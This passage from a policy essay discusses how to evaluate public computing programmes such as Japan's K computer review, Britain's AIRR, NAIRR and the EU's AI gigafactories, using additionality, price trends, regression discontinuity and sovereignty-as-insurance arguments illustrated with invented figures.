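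### Japan's review of 2005

Japan once examined a public computing plan much more rigorously. The Cabinet Office's Council for Science and Technology Policy had to evaluate any new research project that would cost the state about ¥30 billion or more. In autumn 2005 it examined the education ministry's plan to spend ¥115.4 billion over seven years on a supercomputer that could perform 10 quadrillion calculations a second.

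The council was part of the government but outside the ministry that wanted the money. Its panel of eleven, which included computer scientists, a university president and a manager from Toyota, questioned officials twice. The council reached its decision on 28 November, in time to affect the budget. Its published evaluation (Council for Science and Technology Policy, 2005) used five criteria: scientific value, social and economic value, international value, the soundness of the plan, and expected results relative to resources.

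Some of the panel's questions were in effect about the counterfactual. It asked whether concentrating money on one leading machine would squeeze out other computing research, and what the ministry's forecasts of supply and demand were based on. It also asked what the hardware would contribute apart from its size, since other countries would soon build something as large. One member wrote that the managers would have to balance widespread demand against results that only this machine could produce, because dividing the machine among too many users would defeat its purpose.

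The council concluded that the ministry should go ahead, but only after substantial changes. The ministry had proposed joining three kinds of computer, and the council saw no clear need for the combination. In particular, it doubted that a national project should develop vector processors, which perform the same operation on long rows of numbers, for only 0.5 of the 10 quadrillion calculations. It told the ministry to choose specific applications with numerical targets and set up an evaluation body independent of the project's managers. It also scheduled three further checks by August 2007 and warned that the last could lead to a fundamental rethink.

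In hindsight, the review was fairly sound. The companies building the vector part withdrew in 2009, and the project dropped that part. One panel member had predicted that a machine finished around 2012 would not be the fastest in the world. The machine, which became known as the K computer, led the world ranking in 2011 but lost first place in June 2012. The panel member had underestimated it but was right that any lead would be short.

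The council could not measure additionality, since the machine did not yet exist, but it left later evaluators much better material than the evaluators of Alvey or Strategic Computing had. One member had warned that evaluation afterwards would be very difficult without concrete goals for the applications. None of the three current AI programmes has published such goals for what its users should achieve, though independent experts and a financial institution will at least assess the gigafactory bids before the governing board chooses.

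### A full machine and an additional project

Operators of public computers usually report *utilisation*, the share of the available capacity that people use. This is a sensible measure for an operator, since a machine may sit idle because of poor software or slow access procedures. But it is weak evidence of whether the state needed to provide the machine.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme gives computing time to 1,000 projects. Of these, 900 use their full allocation, and 500 would have bought the same capacity from a commercial provider if the programme had refused them. Then:

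900 / 1,000 = 90 per cent of projects used their full allocation

(1,000 − 500) / 1,000 = 50 per cent of projects were additional

Both figures are correct, and the sponsor will be able to publish the first without any research. The figures also don't show how many of the additional projects used all their time. That number could be anywhere from 400, if all 100 projects that used less were additional, to 500, if none were.

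Counting projects can still mislead, because projects differ in size. If the 500 that would have paid for commercial capacity were large and well funded, they might have used 80 per cent of the hours, leaving only a fifth of the computing time for work that depended on the programme. They could also have used only a small share of the hours, so an evaluator needs to count both projects and hours.

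The 500 other projects may still have been worth the public money. A university laboratory that saves £100,000 on computing may spend it on another researcher, so the evaluator has to look at the whole laboratory. But if a start-up passed the same saving on to its shareholders, the public gained less.

Numbers of users and papers have the same weakness as utilisation. Some of AIRR's 350 projects would probably have gone ahead without it, and a good research group publishes papers with or without a public computer. It is more useful to ask whether each user, if refused, would have bought computing time, shrunk the project, waited or given up. Users' answers are unreliable while the programme is still deciding whom to support, because admitting to another source of computing weakens an application.

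### Cheaper computing and ageing chips

The answer also changes with time. Suppose a team has only €60,000 and needs 100,000 hours on a chip that rents for €2 an hour. The project costs €200,000, so the team can't do it without help. Now suppose the rental price halves every two years.

| Invented figures | Price per hour | Cost of the project | Can the team pay €60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | €2.00 | €200,000 | No |
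| After 2 years | €1.00 | €100,000 | No |
| After 4 years | €0.50 | €50,000 | Yes |

The team could have paid for the project itself after about three and a half years, so the programme gave it a head start of that length. This may be worth a great deal in a fast-moving field and very little in a slow one. An evaluator who asked in year five whether the team could afford the work would wrongly conclude that it had never needed help. To prevent this mistake, the programme has to record the commercial price of the computing time on the day it grants it.

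Researchers' computing needs also grow. If a competitive project requires twice as much computing each year while the price halves every two years, its cost doubles every two years, so the same team would need €400,000 after two years. The programme would gradually become less important for the projects it was designed for and more important for projects that its ageing machines may be unable to run.

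Falling prices also affect how impressive the sponsors' targets are. Britain plans to spend about £1 billion more on AIRR, a little under three times the £350 million for its first two machines, and to get at least twenty times the capacity. If those machines are the starting point, each new pound has to buy between six and seven times as much computing as before. This figure is rough because the sums may not cover the same running costs. A university with a fixed budget will also be able to buy more computing as prices fall, so an evaluator should compare the expansion with what that university could buy in 2030, not in 2025.

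The size requirement for gigafactories raises a similar problem. EuroHPC JU uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement and expects bidders to install the latest chips. If a new chip did the work of three H100s, 25,000 of them would meet the minimum of 75,000 H100 equivalents. The target is three to four times the capacity of Europe's best AI factory in 2026, but that comparison will be out of date when the first gigafactories open, perhaps in 2028.

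An old machine can stay full long after it has stopped being good value, because its users pay nothing. Running costs can be large. The council in Japan noted a plan to spend about ¥8 billion a year on operating the supercomputer, so ten years of operation would have cost ¥80 billion, more than two thirds of the cost of the project itself. Once users could get the same work done commercially for less than a machine's electricity and maintenance, the sponsor should switch it off and give them money for commercial computing instead.

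### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

When a programme has more applicants than places, some of the rejected applicants can serve as a comparison group. Reviewers typically score each application and accept those that reach a certain mark. If the cut-off is 70, projects with 70 points are probably much like those with 69, so a sharp difference in their later results is likely to come from the computing time. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. It removes much of the selection bias that affected the studies of Japanese consortia, because it compares applicants of similar strength.

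In an invented example, 40 projects scored between 70 and 74 and got computing time, and 26 of them finished their planned work within two years. Another 40 scored between 65 and 69 and got none, and 16 of them finished.

26/40 − 16/40 = 65% − 40% = 25 percentage points

Some of that gap reflects better projects. If, on each side of the cut-off, a score five points higher goes with a finishing rate 5 percentage points higher, the computing time accounts for about 20 percentage points of the gap.

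Rejected applicants may also get time later. According to Granted, NAIRR allocates its resources in monthly cycles, so a refusal might delay a project by only a few weeks. If 95 per cent of the accepted projects used the computers, and 15 per cent of the rejected ones did so after applying again, the two groups would differ by 80 percentage points in use. The effect on a project that used the time would then be 20 / 0.80 = 25 points.

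The main practical difficulty is the small number of projects. With 40 projects on each side of the cut-off, chance could move the result by about 21 percentage points in either direction, so the true effect might be close to zero. With 400 on each side, the margin falls to about 7 points. AIRR had only about 350 projects in its first six months, and presumably most were not near any cut-off, so its managers would have to combine several years of applications.

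An evaluator can't reconstruct the necessary records afterwards, so a new programme should keep the following from its first round.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every application, including the rejected ones | Provides the comparison group |
| Each reviewer's score, the cut-off, and any exception with its reason | Shows who was close to the line and whether officials moved anyone across it |
| Hours requested, granted and used | Separates the offer of time from its use |
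| Commercial price of those hours on the day of the decision | Shows what the applicant could have afforded then |
| The applicant's plan in case of refusal, which reviewers do not see | Gives an early answer on additionality |
| Agreement to answer a survey two and five years later | Rejected applicants otherwise have little reason to reply |

NEDO makes later surveys a condition of its funding, and a compute programme could go further and make them a condition of applying.

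The method has limits that more data would not remove. It measures the effect on borderline projects, while the best applicants may gain much more from the computers or may already have had other sources. Officials can raise a favoured application's score from 69 to 70 to get it over the cut-off. A rejected team might also abandon its project because an accepted rival published first, which would make the programme look more useful than it was. If nobody ranks the applications, there is no cut-off. This could be a problem at NAIRR, since Granted describes its allocation as something other than a grant competition. In that case NSF could draw lots among the acceptable applications for the last places, which would give an even cleaner comparison.

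The method also cannot show whether Europe should have built gigafactories at all, because there will be at most seven, chosen from a few bids, and their effects will reach far beyond the winners. But the method could be used to study the smaller firms that apply for free computing time on them.

### Industrial aims

Governments also want these programmes to create companies. The British government's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit invests in start-ups, and the successful ones can receive up to a million hours on the chips of Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Because the government picks these firms for their promise and gives them money, computing time and official approval all at once, an evaluator will find it very hard to say how much of any growth came from the computing time. The unit could offer some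 of its chosen firms only the money, or offer the money and computing time in a different order, and compare the firms.

Europe also hopes its own suppliers will benefit. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid in which Nokia would provide the network between sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. If the bid wins, Nokia's contract will count as a benefit to a European company whether or not European AI firms ever use the computers. An evaluator should therefore count benefits to suppliers and users separately.

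Demand from those users is uncertain. *EU plans for ai (giga)factories* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, asks in its title whether the sites will be "sanctuaries of innovation, or cathedrals in the desert". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that bidders may rely on large global cloud companies as their main customers, especially early on, and that the services those companies run there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Bidders must explain how they will widen their customer base later. A gigafactory could therefore be 90 per cent full, and financially sound, mainly because American companies were renting it. It would then do well on utilisation but poorly on the programme's aim of reducing dependence on those companies.

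### Capacity that is worth having even if little used

EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and keep control of the gigafactories. This aim needs to be evaluated separately, because a computer can contribute to sovereignty without leading to any additional research projects.

In 2005 a member of the Japanese panel argued against people who thought Japan could simply buy its fastest computers abroad, saying that the United States treated such machines as military facilities, so whether it would supply them depended on politics. The member also argued that one-sided dependence was bad for Japan's security and that a country that relied entirely on others would lose the skill to solve large problems. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies,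 likewise calls for European businesses and researchers not to depend solely on foreign providers. On this view a public computer is a kind of insurance, so low use is not an objection to it.

The argument is serious. The White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers showed that a friendly government may restrict access to AI for its own reasons. The argument is strongest for services that a country couldn't do without for even a month, such as hospital or military services that might come to run on AI.

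Supporters of spare public computing capacity as insurance should still say how large a loss it would have to prevent. If the capacity costs €500 million a year, and the chance of losing foreign computing in any year is 2 per cent, it pays for itself only if it would prevent a loss of at least €500 million / 0.02 = €25 billion when that happens. Both inputs are invented, and nobody can measure the real probability. Using the machine for ordinary research lowers the required loss. If that research is worth €300 million a year, and managers can interrupt it in an emergency, the required loss falls to (€500 million − €300 million) / 0.02 = €10 billion.

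Computers also make a poor stockpile because, unlike oil, chips become outdated within a few years, and people who rarely run a large system get worse at running it. The gigafactories would protect Europe if a foreign cloud company withdrew its service, since the machines would be in Europe and under European control. They would offer much less protection if the United States stopped selling the chips, because the existing ones would keep working for a while but nobody could replace or expand them. EuroHPC JU recognises this problem. Bidders must plan for a European-controlled software stack by the fourth year, and EuroHPC JU encourages them to adopt European hardware gradually.

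Besides checking that the contracts contain these conditions, the EU could test them with a drill. For one month, a gigafactory would run a few essential public services without updates, remote support or replacement parts from outside Europe, while an independent team recorded what failed and how long the staff took to repair it. The drill could also include moving lower-priority users off the machine, to show whether the capacity that researchers use every day would be available in an emergency.
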